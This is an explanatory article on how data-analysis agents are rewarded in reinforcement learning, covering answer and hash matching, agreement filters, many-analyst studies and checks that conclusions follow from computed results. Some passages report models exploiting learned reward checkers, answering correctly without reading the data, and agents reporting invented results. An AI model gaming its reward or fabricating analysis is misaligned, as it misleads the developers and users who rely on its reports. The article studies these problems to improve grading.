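# Grading open-ended data analysis by whether the conclusion follows from the computation

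## How answers to data questions are turned into rewards

A data-analysis agent is a language model connected to a program that runs code. A user gives it data files and a question. The model writes code, reads the output, often writes more code, and then states an answer. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, including the reasoning, code, outputs and final answer. *Computed results* are the values, tables and test statistics that the code produces. Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning. A program or a second model gives each rollout a score, called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded rollouts more likely.

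The usual reward method, *answer matching*, depends only on the final answer. Developers store one correct answer for each question, the *reference answer*, and reward the model only when its answer equals the stored one, exactly or within a tolerance. This works well for "what is the average account balance in this file?" but badly for "what matters most for customer churn?" (churn is the loss of customers), because two careful analysts can measure importance in different ways and name different factors. An *open-ended analytical question* is one that more than one defensible analysis can answer, possibly with different conclusions. For such questions, a developer can instead check whether the model's conclusion follows from the results it computed. Answer matching still has real strengths, and most existing data-analysis tasks are designed for it.

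### From a score to an update

The finance-software company Ramp has documented a small training run of this kind. Ramp's *Building Fast & Accurate Agents with Prime-RL Post Training* describes how its engineers trained an open-source model from the Qwen family to find figures in business spreadsheets. Each task consists of an artificial workbook, a question (for instance, the net revenue of one region over three months) and a known answer. The model can list the sheets, read up to 1,000 cells at a time and run Python, and it has 15 turns. The reward for a finished rollout is

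$$R = 1.0\cdot\text{correct} + 0.1\cdot\text{efficiency} + 0.05\cdot\text{concise}.$$

The first term counts only if the model's last line contains an answer of the expected type that exactly equals the stored one. The other two terms favour short routes and short replies among the correct rollouts, and they are too small to make up for a wrong answer. Nobody labels the individual steps, so a rollout that opened the right sheet and then misread a cell scores no better on correctness than one that never found the sheet.

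A reward on its own is hard to interpret, because a correct answer to an easy question is less of an achievement than a correct answer to a hard one. Group-relative training deals with this by sampling several rollouts for the same question and scoring each against the others. Ramp used eight per question, and so does the example configuration in Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, a guide to connecting data-analysis tasks to a training library. The common algorithm is GRPO, group relative policy optimisation. In the form that appears in *BALAR* (2026), whose training part teaches a model to choose informative clinical questions, the score of rollout *i* in a group of *G* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

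$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}}.$$

The quantity $A_i$ is the *advantage*. Training raises the probability of the text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1 and that two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six of the eight are correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. In both cases, each rollout with the rarer outcome has a larger effect on the model.

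If all eight rollouts have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training. The training recipe in *Sports Agent* (2026), a system that answers questions about sports data, therefore discards groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong and samples new ones.

Under this formula, rejecting a correct answer is worse than just withholding a reward, because it trains the model away from what it did. For example, if three of eight rollouts in a group are correct but the checker fails to recognise one of them because of how the model wrote the answer, that rollout gets an advantage of −0.58 instead of about +1.29. The update then makes a sound analysis less likely in future.

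Ramp's run lasted 100 steps, about 26 hours, and raised accuracy on its own held-out tasks from 56.25% to 66.25%. Ramp attributes most of the gain to the model learning to give answers that the checker could parse and wasting fewer turns. An unknown share of the ten-point gain therefore reflects better formatting rather than better analysis, though better formatting is still useful in a product.

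### Matching answers by hash

NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide for developers who build such checks, divides answer matching into four operations: extract the answer from the response, convert it and the reference to comparable forms, compare them, and map the outcome to a reward. In its strictest version the comparison is plain equality. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), a paper on agents that search for information, gives the formula

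$$R_{\mathrm{EM}}(a,\mathcal A)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Norm}(a)=\mathrm{Norm}(a^*) \text{ for some } a^*\in\mathcal A\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the model's answer, $\mathcal A$ the set of accepted answers and Norm a function that removes irrelevant differences such as capital letters and punctuation.

In a variant called *hash matching*, the program compares digests of the two answers. A hash function turns text of any length into a digest, a short string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same digest, and changing a single character produces an unrelated one.

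1. Extract. The program takes the text after the last answer marker in the rollout, so that a figure mentioned in passing does not count as the answer.
2. Normalise. It rewrites that text in a standard form, with lower case, no stray spaces, one notation for percentages and a fixed number of decimals. For a table it also fixes the order of rows and columns.
3. Digest. It applies the hash function to the standard form.
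4. Compare. It holds the digest of the reference answer, which went through the same normalisation beforehand. Equal digests give a reward of 1, unequal digests 0.

For a single number, hashing adds little to a direct comparison. It is more useful for large tables, because one short string represents the whole table, and for counting the distinct answers in a batch of rollouts. It also hides the reference answers. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed hashing answers for this purpose, so that outsiders could test models on subjects such as bioterrorism without anyone publishing the correct answers. The protection is weak when few answers are possible, because anyone can hash each one, such as "yes" and "no", and see which matches.

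The strictness of the check depends on the normalisation. Suppose the question is what share of customers on monthly contracts left within a year, the reference answer is 37.5%, and three rollouts end with "37.5%", "0.375" and "about 38%". The table shows the text that reaches the hash function under three normalisation rules.

| Model's answer | Lower case and trimmed spaces only | Fraction with three decimals | Fraction with two decimals |
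|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.375 | 0.38 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.38 |
| about 38% | about 38% | 0.380 | 0.38 |

With the lightest clean-up, shown in the second column, only the first rollout matches, although the second states the same quantity. Converting percentages to fractions and keeping three decimals makes the first two match, but not the third. Keeping two decimals and dropping the word "about" makes all three match. No rule is right for every question, because whether "about 38%" is acceptable depends on what the user needs the figure for. The developer has to decide that in advance for each question.

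Rounding an answer before hashing it can also reject a close answer and accept a more distant one, because comparing hashes shows only whether the rounded values are equal. With two decimals, 0.384 matches a reference of 0.375 because both round to 0.38, while 0.3749 rounds to 0.37 and fails, though it is ninety times closer. A direct numerical comparison with a tolerance avoids this problem. In its guide, NVIDIA recommends such a comparison for decimal results, with the tolerance based on the task's units and expected precision, and warns that a rule can be too strict and reject valid answers, or too permissive and accept wrong ones. Bricman concluded that questions graded by hash must have narrow, unambiguous answers.

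Developers accept these limits because the check is convenient. A program returns the same score every time, almost instantly and at almost no cost, and needs no second model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, adds that when the computation is known, developers can reason about what behaviour the reward encourages. A learned reward model is an approximation, and the model being trained can learn to exploit its gaps. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which studied mathematical answers, found problems with both kinds of checker. The shortcomings of rule-based checkers hurt training, especially as the trained model grew stronger. Model-based checkers were considerably more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but during training the model came to produce patterns that they wrongly accepted, which inflated the reward.

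Some systems therefore use both methods, though developers more often change the questions instead. *Sports Agent* compares query results with those of a reference query where one exists. For open-ended analysis, it takes three independent verdicts from a judge model (a language model that scores another model's output), so the reward is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

### Fitting the questions to the check

*What Broke & Why* recommends making a task checkable by program whenever possible. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this in *InfiAgent-DABench*, an early and influential data analysis benchmark built from data files on GitHub. They had GPT-4 write open-ended questions about each file, then add constraints on the method and a required answer format until only one answer remained. One question concerned outliers in the credit limits of a group of bank customers. The constraints define an outlier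 as a value more than three standard deviations from the mean, the format requires a single whole number, and the stored answer is 1. An analyst could have defended a different count by using another threshold or a method based on quartiles, but the constraints rule out those choices.

The same treatment can turn a judgement into a fixed label. Another example in the final version of the paper by Hu and colleagues concerns whether life expectancy rises in a straight line with national income. The model fits a regression and obtains an R-squared of about 0.67, meaning that the line accounts for about two thirds of the variation. The stored answer is the figure 0.67 and the verdict "poor fit", though many researchers would call that a respectable fit. Answer matching rewards only the stored verdict, however well a rollout supports a different one with the same figure.

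Hu and colleagues converted open questions to closed ones because, in a pilot test, GPT-4's grades for answers to the open versions agreed with human experts only 67% of the time. Later benchmarks inherited this design, although the result comes from a 2023 model and is weak evidence about current judges. Hu and colleagues also left out questions that need a chart, because they expected such questions would rarely have a closed form. The final benchmark has 603 questions, 257 of them public, on 124 files.

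A larger collection from 2026 follows the same principle. HuggingEnvs, a project that publishes training environments on Hugging Face, offers 5,000 data-analysis tasks for training, 250 for a held-out benchmark and 144 for validation, all with deterministic grading and no judge model. In the standard set-up, the model writes its answer to a text file, and the grading program runs once, after the rollout ends. Each row of the published table contains a question, a stored answer, one of six comparison modes and the permitted numerical error.

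The rows in the Hugging Face table show how answer matching narrows a subject like churn to questions with a fixed answer. One task uses a file of bank customers that analysts commonly use to study why customers leave. The question is the mean of the "Balance" column after normalisation, and the stored answer is 0.3048, with an absolute tolerance of 0.001 and a relative tolerance of 0.005. This is easy to grade but unrelated to why customers leave. Another task does concern the importance of different factors, in a census file on income, but it specifies the ranking given by one algorithm, the Extra Trees classifier.

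Even when the method is named, more than one answer may be reasonable. Another row is about the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour model (which classifies a case by its most similar cases) with two given input columns and "the optimal K value". The stored answer is 0.762. The question does not specify how to divide the data into training and test sets, and a different but reasonable division could shift the accuracy by more than the tolerance of roughly 0.004, so a model could do everything properly and still receive no reward.

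Many developers add a filter that requires several answers to the same question to agree. Hu and colleagues sent each closed question three times to OpenAI's Advanced Data Analysis, a version of ChatGPT that could run Python, and kept the answer only if all three runs gave the same one. Human experts then judged 93% of the stored answers correct and passed 85% of the samples on every criterion. In Bricman's protocol, experts answer one another's questions, and the organiser drops any question if the hashed answers do not match.

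Such a filter tends to remove open-ended questions. If a question has *k* equally likely defensible answers, three runs agree with probability 1/*k*², which is 25% for two answers and about 6% for four. Runs may disagree because one made a mistake or because they used different defensible methods, and the filter does not distinguish these cases. It also lets some open-ended questions through. If nine runs in ten follow the same habit, three runs agree about 73% of the time, and the habitual answer usually becomes the reference. Agreement among runs of one system shows that the system is consistent, but it is weaker evidence for the answer than agreement between independent analysts. Neither kind of agreement can show that no other answer was defensible.

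### Correct answers without the data

A matching answer is also weak evidence that the model analysed the data. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DSGym*, a framework for training and testing data-science agents, by asking models the same questions without the data files. Accuracy should have collapsed if the questions required the data. It fell by only 40.5% on average on QRData, a set of questions on statistical and causal reasoning, and by 44.4% on DiscoveryBench, which covers data-driven discovery. The researchers suggest that the models had seen the material in training, or relied on surface patterns and general knowledge of the field.

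The drop was far larger, 86.8%, on the question set from *InfiAgent-DABench*, probably because its closed-format answers are hard to guess. Examples are the number of outliers in a particular column or a coefficient to two decimals. QRData, by contrast, includes multiple-choice questions. Narrow numerical answers therefore give some protection against guessing, but they exclude most of what an analyst would call a finding.

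The Hugging Face tasks also include questions that a model can answer by guessing. One is which species of iris has the longest sepals on average. The iris data set is one of the most widely used for teaching statistics, so a model can answer "virginica" without opening the file. Another is which group of Western European countries showed synchronised changes in the number of Christians. The stored answer is "Western European countries", so a model can earn the reward by repeating the question.

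Grading only the final answer matters more in training than in testing. A rollout that guessed correctly gets the same reward as one that loaded the file, cleaned it and computed the figure, and in a group-relative scheme it also gets the same advantage. A group in which every rollout guesses correctly has no effect on training, but when only some do, the update strengthens guessing along with analysis.

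In response, Nie and colleagues ran five leading models without the data and removed every question that at least three answered correctly. All the tested models then scored lower on QRData, by up to about 21% in relative terms, and the scores of small open-weight models fell the most. This filter reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a question that two of the five models can guess remains in the set.

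For a new set of 90 bioinformatics questions, they also required two experts to agree. One wrote the question and a worked solution, and the other tried to solve it using only the question and the data. If their answers differed, the pair dropped or rewrote the question. This agreement filter is stricter, using independent people instead of repeated runs, and it narrows the set of questions in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that many scientific workflows allow several valid interpretations, and their framework does not cover these workflows.

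## Questions that several sound analyses answer differently

Even a small table can support more than one valid interpretation. Suppose a company had 1,000 customers and 250 of them left last year. A manager asks what matters most for churn, and the data contains two candidate factors, contract type and number of customer support calls.

| Group | Customers | Left | Share that left |
|---|---|---|---|
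| Monthly contract | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Annual contract | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Three or more support calls | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| Fewer than three support calls | 800 | 140 | 17.5% |

Suppose four rollouts end with these answers:

- Answer A compares rates. Frequent callers left at a rate 37.5 points higher than other customers, and monthly customers at a rate 30 points higher than annual ones, so A names support calls.
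- Answer B counts departures. At the annual customers' rate, 50 of the monthly customers would have left instead of 200, a difference of 150. For frequent callers the same calculation gives 35 instead of 110, a difference of 75, so B names contract type.
- Answer C has the same table as A and also names support calls, but says that preventing the calls would save 75 customers. The table cannot show this, because unhappy customers may both call and leave.
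- Answer D also names support calls, but its code counted calls made to cancel as support calls. Some departing customers therefore look like frequent callers, and the table itself is wrong.

A and B are both sound. A ranks the factors by $p_1-p_0$, where $p_1$ is the rate of leaving in the higher-risk group and $p_0$ is the rate in the other group. B ranks them by $n_1(p_1-p_0)$, where $n_1$ is the size of the higher-risk group. The rankings differ because 500 customers have monthly contracts and only 200 are frequent callers. A's measure suits a manager who wants to know which customers are most at risk, and B's suits one who wants to know where most of the losses occur.

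Other common measures don't settle the question. The ratio of the two rates is higher for contract type (4.0 against 3.1), while the correlation with leaving is 0.346 for both factors. The table also doesn't show how much the factors overlap. If most frequent callers have monthly contracts, a regression with both factors could produce yet another ranking.

Answer matching fails here whichever answer the developer stores. If the reference answer is "contract type", B earns the reward and A, C and D get zero. If it is "support calls", A, C and D earn the reward and B gets zero. If the developer accepts both, all four answers pass.

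### Four sources of disagreement

Sound analysts can disagree because of the wording of a question, the definition of its terms, the method for estimating a quantity, or the choice of the quantity itself.

"Matters most" could mean the factor that best predicts who will leave, the one behind the most departures, or the one that the company could most usefully change. The manager can resolve this by saying which one they mean. Wording can also influence analysts without anyone noticing. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data and asked how several features of the market had changed. Every agent fitted a straight-line trend, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had calculated relative changes. Gao and Xiao suggest that their instruction sheet, which specified an average yearly change in percentage points,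 may explain part of the difference.

Definitions determine what the analyst counts. A churned customer might be one who cancelled, one who let a contract lapse, or one who has bought nothing for 90 days, and each definition gives a different count from the same file. In a second experiment, Gao and Xiao had agents re-run ten published studies with many combinations of defensible choices. One study's conclusion held, with the same sign and statistical significance, in 58% of the analyses that kept its definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used a different one.

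Analysts who agree on what to measure may still choose different methods, such as adjusting for different factors or treating outliers differently. Some of the market agents measured efficiency by autocorrelation, the degree to which one price movement predicts the next. Those that used the absolute value found a median rise of 1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found a fall of 0.6%. One could also call these different quantities, since the line between method and quantity isn't sharp.

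A and B disagree only about which quantity to measure. The market data contain a larger example, in which agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. Both can be right, because dollar volume is the number of shares multiplied by their price, and the price rose over the period. The choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variance in the agents' estimates of the volume trend.

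A developer can write the question so that it settles all four matters, as closed formats do. Clearer wording and definitions usually help the user too. Prescribing the quantity and the method has a bigger drawback, because choosing them is much of what the user wanted an analyst to do.

### Many human teams with the same data

Researchers have measured such disagreement by giving many teams the same data and hypothesis. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues recruited 61 analysts in 29 teams to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and every referee they had played under in their careers. Two raters who did not know the research question had coded the players' skin tone from photographs.

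The teams' odds ratios compare the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players with the odds for the lightest-skinned, so a value of 1 means no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against darker players and nine found no significant relationship. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables and disagreed, among other things, about whether to adjust for a player's club and league. The data included these only as of the time of collection, and many players had changed clubs since receiving their cards. Neither the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, nor their colleagues' ratings of the analyses explained the variation in the estimates.

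The full range exaggerates the disagreement. Of the 29 estimates, 24 lie between 1.02 and 1.48, and the largest has a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so it is almost uninformative. Answer matching would still work poorly. If a developer stored the median of 1.31 as the correct answer and accepted anything within 5% of it, only eight of the 29 teams would earn the reward.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test in brain imaging. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, a later paper that reused the results, describes the design. Seventy teams received raw scans of 108 people making risky decisions, along with optional preprocessed versions. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to a feature of the task. According to *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary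 on the study, the share of teams answering yes ranged from 5.7% to 84.3% across the questions. Most teams agreed on questions near either end of that range, so the amount of disagreement depended heavily on the question.

*fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a later study of optical brain imaging, compared 38 submissions and found that at least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about one data set. Teams tended to agree more when earlier literature strongly supported a hypothesis. Grading questions of that kind against a stored answer may do little harm.

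The widest divergence came from *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), which asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams had survey data from 31 countries, collected in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016, and two measures of immigration: the share of immigrants in the population and the yearly change in it. They submitted their plans before running their models.

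A little more than half of the 1,253 models with numerical results showed no significant effect. A quarter showed a significant negative effect, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% showed a significant positive one. Sixteen teams drew separate conclusions for the two measures of immigration, which brought the total to 89 conclusions. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in the other 12 that the data could not test it.

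Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the variation. They identified 166 decisions and team characteristics, and used the 107 shared by at least three teams to predict the results. Research design explained 2.6% of the variance in the numerical results, the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained. Some of the unexplained variance may come from mistakes, since a few teams changed their results after the organisers failed to reproduce them. Most of it probably comes from small choices and combinations of choices that nobody could list in advance.

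The teams also read similar results differently. The share of a team's tests that statistically supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions. Even a grader with a complete record of the computed results would not have been able to predict what many of these researchers concluded.

All four studies gave the analysts specific hypotheses to test. In its summary of the football study, the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* leaves open-ended questions and a freer choice of measures to future projects. Sound answers to "what matters most for churn?" probably differ more, because the question does not name the factor to test, but these studies did not measure how much more.

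### AI agents as the analysts

Coordinating dozens of research teams takes months or years, whereas AI agents can repeat the exercise in about a day. The market experiment by Gao and Xiao took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. It used 100 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6, each working alone on ten years of trades and quotes for a large index fund. The agents tested six hypotheses and, as with the brain scans, disagreed much more on some than on others. The middle half of their estimates spanned 0.43 percentage points a year for quoted spread (the gap between buying and selling prices) and 10.69 points for trading volume.

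Agents running on different models tended to choose different measures. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio, another standard measure. To measure trading volume, 60 of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of the 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models.

Habits like these undermine the three-run agreement filter. With the Codex agents, three runs would choose the same measure of volume about 92% of the time, and the stored answer would almost always be that volume fell. With the Claude agents, assuming that all the others used dollars, three runs would agree about 28% of the time, usually that volume rose. The developer's choice of model would largely decide both whether the question passed the filter and which conclusion counted as correct.

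Letting agents criticise one another did not produce a better-founded consensus. After other AI agents reviewed their work in writing, 42% of the agents switched measures, but the spread of estimates hardly changed. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five highest-rated reports. This narrowed the spread by 80% to 99% within the measures on which agents converged, mostly through imitation. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

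Analysts also disagree when they measure the same quantity. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, specified the quantity in advance and ran agents 4,946 times on three data sets, including the football data, using four language models. A separate model read the full record of each run and rejected those with invented results, the wrong quantity or other clear failures, which left 3,303 runs, or 67%. In the data on television news and political views, the remaining runs differed even on the direction of the effect. They used different numbers of control variables and types of regression, and they calculated standard errors and pooled survey years differently.

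The auditor was itself a language model, so some of the runs it passed may have been unsound. Bertran and colleagues also found that instructions could change the results. Across the data sets, the share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt encouraged an aggressive search for support than when it called the hypothesis implausible. The audit narrowed this gap but did not close it. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference, which agrees with the football and immigration studies, where prior beliefs explained little.

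*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gives beliefs a larger role. Agents told to hold opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, in four fields from political science to biology. The paper also cites evidence that researchers for and against immigration tended towards opposite findings. How much beliefs matter is therefore unsettled, but agents can diverge even when they aren't told what to believe. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that repeated runs with the same prompt and settings produced different outputs, although it tested only one task and did not let the models revise their code.

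A grader could store every defensible answer and reward a match with any of them, but it is hard to list every defensible analysis. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that when Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 items from their agents' analyses into a fixed list of choices, about a third did not fit, and that in one case an unlisted decision changed the conclusion.

It is also hard to decide what belongs on such a list. For the ten published studies, Gao and Xiao had one agent propose 1,857 options and another judge them against fixed criteria. The second agent rated 952 valid, 281 invalid and 624 questionable, so about a third of the options had no clear status. For the churn question, the list of acceptable answers would contain both factors, so a grader using it would also accept C and D.

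### Keeping a target that a program can check

A developer may reasonably prefer to change the task and keep a strict check. One way is to specify the method so fully that every correct rollout produces the same output. Some evidence suggests that this reduces disagreement. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one team from the football study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's estimate. The other way, *held-out scoring*, is to leave the method open and ask for predictions, which a program can compare with outcomes the model has not seen.

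*DARE-bench* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches in 6,300 tasks built from public data sets on Kaggle, a site for sharing data and holding modelling contests. In the tasks with a prescribed method, the instructions cover the workflow from cleaning the data to fitting the model. The researchers add faulty values to about 20% of the training data so the agent has something to clean. A reference program follows the same instructions, and a rollout scores 1 if its predictions exactly match the program's and 0 otherwise.

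In the tasks with a free method, the agent can use any model it likes, and the score depends on how well it predicts the hidden values. For numerical outcomes, the score is R-squared, with negative values raised to zero. For categories it is *macro-F1*, which averages a separate score for each category:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of cases the agent correctly placed in the category, $FP$ is the number it wrongly placed there, and $FN$ is the number it missed. Averaging over categories prevents an agent from scoring well just by predicting the most common one.

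Both kinds of target work as training signals. Shu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on these tasks by reinforcement learning and raised its total score from 4.39 to 37.40. They used GRPO but removed its group normalisation, which had made training unstable. The model's score also rose from 18.23 to 40.00 on tasks adapted from another benchmark, DSBench, so what it learnt carried over to a different task set. Much of the gain came from completing more tasks. On the free-method tasks, failures from exceeding the execution limit halved, while the quality of predictions among successful attempts rose much less than the total score, from 54.18 to 62.55.

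A further experiment shows that training on the two targets develops different skills. The researchers fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on successful rollouts from one kind of task, the other, or both.

| Training tasks | Classification, prescribed method | Classification, free method | Regression, prescribed method | Regression, free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.11 | 30.71 | 15.21 | 35.86 |
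| Prescribed method only | 40.99 | 22.38 | 47.82 | 27.85 |
| Free method only | 11.71 | 45.69 | 18.84 | 45.38 |
| Both | 38.58 | 43.82 | 39.13 | 51.00 |

Training only on tasks with prescribed methods made the model worse at choosing its own. Training only on tasks that let the model choose lowered its prescribed-method score for classification but slightly raised it for regression. Training on a mixture of the two improved all four scores, which is a strong reason to use both kinds of task if a developer wants an agent that follows instructions and predicts well.

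Prescribing the method excludes every other sound method, and it tests whether the agent can carry out a plan rather than make one. Requiring an exact match can also be stricter than good practice. In one failed rollout, the agent did not set the random seed before fitting the model, so its predictions differed from the reference program's and it scored zero, even though a model fitted with another seed is often just as good.

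Looser checks allow more variety, but someone has to decide how much. In *D3-Gym*, Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a separate scoring script for each of 565 scientific tasks, with its own measures and tolerances. On 50 further tasks, they compared scripts generated this way with ones written by doctoral students, using 424 solutions from AI agents. The verdicts agreed 87.5% of the time, but most of the solutions were wrong, so even scripts from a simpler procedure that never accepted a correct solution reached 86.1%. The generated scripts accepted only 66.1% of the solutions that the students' scripts passed. Moussa and colleagues used the scripts to select rollouts for fine-tuning, so a wrongly rejected solution was just left out of the training data, whereas in group-relative training it would be penalized.

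Held-out scoring avoids much of this, because it accepts any method that predicts well. It suits the question "who will leave?", since the company can wait and see which customers go, but not "what matters most?", since no later event reveals the answer. A developer could try to make the second question predictive by asking which factor alone better predicts departures. If new customers follow the same proportions as the invented table, predicting that every frequent caller will leave gives a macro-F1 of 0.67, and predicting that every monthly customer will leave gives 0.63, so support calls rank first. But if the developer scores only the category of customers who leave, the figures are 0.49 and 0.53, and contract type ranks first. The developer therefore still has to make a choice, now between scores instead of quantities.

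A held-out score also does not measure the conclusion that accompanies the predictions. If A, B and C all submitted the same predictive model with their answers, they would earn the same reward, even though A and B name different factors and C promises a saving that its table cannot support.

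## What it means for a conclusion to follow from a computation

According to Answer C, preventing support calls would save 75 customers. The table in C's own rollout doesn't support this, so a grader can reject it without a reference answer. A *link check* compares every *claim* in a model's conclusion, meaning every statement specific enough to test, with the computed results of the same rollout. A claim passes if it follows from those results.

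### The last step in a chain

*SCIRIGOR* (Liu, Nie et al., 2026), a benchmark built from published scientific analyses, treats an analysis as a chain from data through a transformation and a computed result to a claim. Each step can fail on its own, as the churn example shows.

| Step | Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data to transformation | Did the code select and prepare the right records? | D's code counts calls made to cancel as support calls |
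| Transformation to result | Did the code compute the right quantity correctly? | The code divides the 110 departed callers by all 1,000 customers and reports a rate of 11% instead of 55% |
| Result to claim | Does the claim follow from the result? | C turns a difference in rates into a promised saving |

The link check covers only the last row. The other two rows concern *result fidelity*, which is whether a computed result is right for the question and the data.

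A claim passes the link check if a careful reader who accepted all the rollout's computed results as correct, and who knew the question and the origin of the data, would have good reason to accept the claim as worded. A claim has full support only if the results are also right:

$$\text{supported}(c)=\text{fidelity}(R;D,q)\ \wedge\ \text{link}(c;R,K).$$

Here $c$ is the claim, $R$ the computed results, $D$ the data, $q$ the question, and $K$ the context, meaning $q$ and what is known about how the data arose. The symbol $\wedge$ means both conditions must hold. Neither term contains a reference answer, so A and B can both pass. The link term doesn't contain the raw data either, so a reader can apply it without repeating the analysis.

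The link check treats the results as correct, including their labels. D's table has a row labelled "three or more support calls", and if the label is accurate, that row supports D's conclusion. D therefore passes the link check and fails on result fidelity. A stricter check could compare the label with what the code counted, but that would require auditing the code, and one mistake would then count against two steps.

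A model can still misdescribe a correctly labelled number. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a data-analysis agent that records its claims while it works, using two operations. *Bind* attaches a sentence to a value in the running program. *Infer* draws a new claim from earlier ones and may not add facts that they don't contain. The program can confirm that a bound value exists, but this guarantees only the value's *provenance*, the record of which data and code produced it, and not that the sentence describes it correctly. In the churn table, 55% of frequent callers left, while 44% of those who left were frequent callers. A sentence saying that 55% of those who left were frequent callers would be false, even though it cites a real value.

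Even a true claim fails if no computed result supports it, as when a model answers the iris question without opening the file.

### Validity and soundness

Logicians call an argument *valid* if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument "All monthly customers left last year, and Maria was a monthly customer, so Maria left" is valid because the conclusion must be true if both premises are, but it is not sound because 300 of the 500 monthly customers stayed.

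The link check is like testing whether an argument is valid, and result fidelity is like testing whether its premises are true. A and B pass both. C's numbers are accurate but its conclusion doesn't follow from them, while D's conclusion follows from a table that is wrong.

The parallel is imperfect because few useful conclusions from data are strictly valid. Every number in the churn table could be right, and next year's frequent callers could still turn out to be loyal. Jin and colleagues allow for this by having their judge model accept a conclusion that is "logically entailed by, or at least clearly licensed by" its premises. Liu and colleagues use the stricter word "entailed", but they fix the permitted strength and scope of each claim beforehand.

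If conclusions had to be strictly entailed by the computation, a model could report little except arithmetic. A looser standard requires a grader to decide how much support is enough, and two graders may decide differently. Graders can partly address this by considering how confidently a conclusion is worded. "Frequent callers will leave at a higher rate next year" needs stronger evidence than "frequent callers are likely to leave at a higher rate next year", so the same table can support the second claim but not the first.

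### The conditions for a claim

The table lists conditions a claim must meet to follow from the results, each with a claim about the churn data that breaks it.

| Condition | Claim that breaks it | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Same quantity | "Most customers who left were frequent callers." | Most frequent callers left; 44% of those who left were frequent callers |
| Same direction | "Customers on annual contracts were more likely to leave." | They were less likely to leave, 10% against 40% |
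| Same size | "Frequent callers were five times as likely to leave." | About 3.1 times |
| Same population | "Across the industry, frequent callers leave more often." | A statement about this company's customers last year |
| Same uncertainty | "Support calls will certainly rank first again next year." | Support calls ranked first last year, by rate |
| No stronger causal reading than the design allows | "Preventing the calls would save 75 customers." | Frequent callers left more often, for whatever reason |
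| No silence about contrary results | "Frequent callers left more often", when another result in the rollout limits this to one group | The same statement with the limit attached |

Liu and colleagues check direction, magnitude, population, uncertainty, inferential strength (how firmly the claim is worded) and causal scope. Their cases show how easily an analyst can compute one quantity correctly and then make a claim about another. One case covers 37,648 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) on the biology site bioRxiv. Evolutionary biology had the highest share later published in a journal, 51.5%, while neuroscience had the largest number, 2,608. "Neuroscience preprints do best" is therefore true of the number published but not the share, as with contract type and support calls.

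A less obvious mistake with the same data is to conclude that journals had stopped accepting preprints because the share published is close to zero for the newest ones. Those preprints had the least time to reach a journal. The computed result is the share published *so far*, not the share that will eventually be published.

Conclusions that reach beyond the population studied often also make causal claims the analysis can't support. Another case divides the inequality in research grants from the US National Institutes of Health into differences within and between groups of scientists. Differences within groups contribute more to the total, whether the analysis groups scientists by career stage, gender, race or degree. These results describe only how money is spread among scientists who already hold grants, not unsuccessful applicants, so they don't support the conclusion that gender has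 little effect on who gets funded. Dividing a total into parts also doesn't identify the cause of any part.

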